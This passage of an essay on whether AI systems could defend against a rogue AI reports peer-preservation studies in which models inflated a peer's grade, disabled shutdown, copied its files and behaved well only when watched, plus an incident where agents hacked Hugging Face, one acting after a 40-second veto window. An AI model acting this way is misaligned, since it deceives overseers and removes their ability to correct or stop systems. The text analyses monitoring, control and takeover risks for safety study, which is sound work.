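Rejecting a piece of work is a mild sanction, but restraining the tenth system may mean switching it off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would go along with shutting down another AI system. In one scenario, a model working for a fictional company grades another AI agent's answers, which are bad enough that an honest grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. In another, the model has to clear a server that holds the files the other agent needs to exist.

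All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other agent. They raised its score, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its files to another server, or behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. The rates varied greatly between models and scenarios, up to 99 percent. They tended to be higher when the two agents had cooperated well in the past, but some models protected even agents that had treated them badly. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting anyone.

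The researchers don't know why the models do this. They told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be imitation of human behavior, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity." Only solidarity would support Yudkowsky's and Kokotajlo's expectation that AI systems will side with one another against people.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, offers some evidence against solidarity among AIs as the explanation. It confirmed that models favor their peers, and more so after good cooperation, though one model's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the person about as much as the AI. They seem reluctant to cause harsh consequences for anyone they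 have worked with. This tendency was stronger in the smallest models of one family than in the largest, so it may weaken as models improve.

If reluctance is the cause, developers might avoid some of the problem by having a monitor report only what happened and letting people decide the penalty. Vaid's reviewer, which had to judge submissions but not shut anyone down, was strict. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

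The scenarios are also artificial. Google DeepMind found that prompt wording largely explained earlier reports of models resisting their own shutdown, and the same could be true here. In Potter and colleagues' standard setup, both agents are named after the same model family. Their follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, adds pairs from different families, which are closer to the ten-developer case. It also includes a version where the file at risk is a customer database, to distinguish concern for another agent from a habit of saving valuable data.

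### What the law would let a defender do

Even if the nine are willing to act, they would be at a disadvantage, the Existential Risk Observatory argues, because an attacking AI can ignore the law. It can break into servers, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate people. A defending AI acts for a person or company that is liable for its actions, so it has to stay within the law and its owner's instructions. The Observatory suggests that LeCun's good AI may therefore have no right to stop the bad one.

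Operating legally also helps a defender, because it can openly use its owner's money, staff and communication channels. Officials may cooperate with it, and the public has more reason to believe its warnings. A hidden attacker has to do without most of this help or obtain it by fraud. Whether these advantages make up for the restrictions depends partly on which institution runs the defender. The Observatory considers several institutions, which would have very different powers in the ten-developer case.

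| Who runs the defending AI | What it could do about the tenth system | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' computers and remove the tenth from them | Needs permission to enter anyone else's computers |
| Police | Search the developer's premises and shut the system down | Need legal grounds, and have little authority abroad |
| Army | Disable a data center by force, even in another country | Could start a war |
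| Intelligence service | Watch foreign projects secretly and sabotage them | Few outsiders can check what the service or its AI does |

A private defender is the easiest to set up, since companies already pay for computer security. It could keep the tenth system out of hospitals and banks, but it would need the consent of the tenth's developer to access the computers where the tenth runs, and the developer may not believe anything is wrong. Some people expect an unaligned AI to stay where it is and make itself useful until its developer follows its advice on everything. That developer would probably ask the system whether to let the investigators in.

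METR's investigation shows how heavily outside investigators depend on an AI system's owner, even when the owner cooperates. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, answered their questions and gave them more data than it had at first. But it also limited them to one short period and seven questions, could remove non-public information from their report, and had already locked away the model responsible for most of the attack. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the online summary of METR's report, objected that the investigation wasn't really independent. One wanted a law giving outside investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

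Police could act without the developer's consent, but only if the tenth system, or someone using it, appeared to be breaking the law. The system may already have copied itself abroad by the time there is evidence of a crime. It might also gain power entirely by legal means, such as trading, lobbying and selling good products. The Observatory concludes that nobody could lawfully stop an AI that took over without doing anything illegal. Governments could make new rules, but rules broad enough to cover a system that has done nothing wrong would also restrict many harmless ones.

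A defender could break the law in an emergency, but The Observatory expects a public backlash, which would be stronger the more powerful the AI is. In the extreme case, the backlash might be so strong that the defender could continue only if it seized power itself.

Before any confrontation, lawful defenders can still repair software, protect laboratories that handle dangerous organisms and warn people about manipulation, all without entering the tenth's computers. The Observatory thinks such measures could delay the point at which a takeover becomes possible, or prevent it from ever arriving.

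### Whether human approval is fast enough

The nine systems' developers would probably want a person to approve any action against the tenth. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that approval wouldn't be the slowest step. OpenAI's agents found the way in early on July 11, gained much deeper access that afternoon, and lost access only on July 13. A manager who knew about the attack that morning would have had hours to stop it. But OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

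Faster agents would leave people less time to respond. If they worked ten times as fast, an attack that took ten hours would take one, and a person might spend most of that hour understanding the alarm. Agents already made some decisions in July too quickly for people to intervene. One agent announced a risky step on the message board, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead because nobody had answered.

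False alarms would add to the delay. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, ten of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches nearly all of the ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless agents. Staff would receive about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten would be real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 21 people a full eight-hour day. One commenter on METR's report thought that monitoring agents' reasoning would have caught the July attack early. But the commenter worried that in future a few employees would be responsible for thousands of agents and would rely on summaries written by sympathetic AI systems.

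People could instead approve some responses in advance. A monitor might pause a suspicious agent at once, since a pause does little harm if the alarm is false, and leave irreversible actions to a person. In the example, about a thousand harmless agents would lose some time each day, which is tolerable. The same number of false alarms would not be tolerable if the response were to destroy data or bomb a building.

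Advance approval might also help with consent. Companies that rent out computing power could require every customer to accept such pauses, so a monitor wouldn't have to persuade the tenth system's developer during a crisis. That requirement wouldn't reach a developer that owned its data centers, unless a government imposed the same condition.

### When the defender is the danger

Each of these solutions gives the defending AI more power. A system that can enter every data center, pause any agent and act before people have looked at the evidence has much of what an unaligned system would need to take over. Suppose the tenth system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a defender would prevent four out of five such catastrophes. Creating the defender then reduces the total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 8 percent.

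Even that estimate is too optimistic if similar training has given the defender and the tenth the same flaw, because the defender would then fail in exactly the situations people built it to handle. A defender with different origins is less likely to share the flaw, but a government that wants the most capable model may have only two or three to choose from.

A perfectly obedient defender is also dangerous. The Observatory calls for an AI that serves as security company, police, army or intelligence service to answer reliably to a country's political leadership, which protects people from a disobedient machine but not from the leaders. Today, a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs officers and soldiers to go along, and an AI that follows every order would remove that need. To prevent this, somebody would have to decide which orders the defender must refuse.

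The Observatory also mentions a defender that acts as a sovereign and answers to no government. It might need its own democratic mandate, which the Observatory doubts voters would accept. Such a system could act against the tenth anywhere and without delay, but if its goals were wrong, nobody would have the authority to stop it, and probably nobody would be able to.

A government could reduce these risks by dividing the work. One developer's system might watch for violations, and a second developer's system might check the first's reports. Only people could order the use of force, with a court reviewing their decisions. The second system would have to be willing to report the first, even if the two had worked well together for years.
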